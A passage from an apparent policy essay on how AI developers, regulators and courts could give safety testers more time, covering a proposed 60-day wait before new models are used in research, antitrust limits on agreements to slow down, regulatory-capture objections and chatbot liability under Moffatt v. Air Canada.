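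The accord covers most of the leading American developers at once, which no company's own policy can do. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor. A company that hires a strict auditor can't be sure that its rivals will do the same, and it may lose time to a rival with a less strict one.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. These standards could include a minimum testing window for major releases. Without one, an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as described even if its red team had only three days to test a new model.

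### Proposals to slow down together

In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading developers to negotiate a common, externally verifiable framework for pacing AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country or group of countries may build AI above a certain level of ability. It suggests the United States might start with its own regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement.

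Amodei set out a more detailed plan on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. The government could block a model that testers found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.

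A 60-day wait would give testers about 43 working days, more than twice what the EU's Code recommends. If the wait applied to every leading developer, none would fall behind in research by using it for testing. Evaluators inside each company could check its computing records to confirm that it was following the rule. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, which gives testers only ten working days.

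The proposed wait restricts only one use of a model. A developer could presumably sell a chatbot to the public while waiting to use the same model for research, so people who test for bias or emotional dependence might gain no time. Amodei's other proposals would have to protect their work.

The wait may be a fairly weak way to slow AI down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to an existing forecasting model of AI progress. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. These results depend on one speculative forecast, but even if they are right, the wait could still help testers, who need more time with each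 model whether or not superintelligence arrives later.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). This would tie progress to evidence instead of a number of days, so testers could in principle take as long as they needed. But someone has to define the thresholds and judge the proof, and Anthropic found its own thresholds too ambiguous to apply with confidence.

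The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal OpenAI made earlier in the year. It found that the company explained in detail how federal law should override state laws but said much less about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing.

Some politicians think all of this is too little. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's essay by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. He has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI.

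### Could an agreement to wait be illegal?

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers lose the benefit of competition. Two companies that agreed to delay their releases for four more weeks of testing could break this law, even if the public would be safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The US Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

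On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed schedule would be, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks about release dates.

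Amodei acknowledges that some coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, and has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use safety talks to agree on prices or hold back a cheaper product.

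A law that requires every developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. They are also generally free to lobby together for such a law. In the meantime, each company can decide on its own to test for longer and tell the public it has done so.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

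David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation serve the companies being regulated. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small companies that make custom models cannot.

Fixed costs do burden small developers more. If a compulsory evaluation cost $5 million, it would take half the annual budget of a start-up that spends $10 million a year, but only about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends sparing them unnecessary work.

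Exempting companies based only on size is risky because a small company can also release a dangerous model, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do, and to let small developers use a cheap test to show that their models fall well below the danger level. Public funding for the remaining evaluations would also help.

Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the accusation very well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company mainly looking for protection would probably ask for the opposite. The proposed wait might also help smaller rivals catch up, since it would apply only to powerful new models. Anthropic may still benefit from the plan as a whole, but the plan could be good policy even so.

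### Companies that only build on a model

Almost none of these measures would give the airline's testers more time. The EU's AI Act mainly requires the airline to tell customers they are talking to an AI, and the American rules are aimed at the developers of the largest models. The airline has to worry more about privacy law and lawsuits from customers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him. He had asked about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and the chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after traveling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

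The ruling makes it hard for a company to blame its software, but the amount would not pay for a day of testing. Lawsuits are more likely to affect a launch date when one mistake, such as a leak of booking records, could harm thousands of customers who can sue together. They will do little for a customer whom the assistant treats cruelly but who loses no money, so the airline has to decide how long to test for such treatment.
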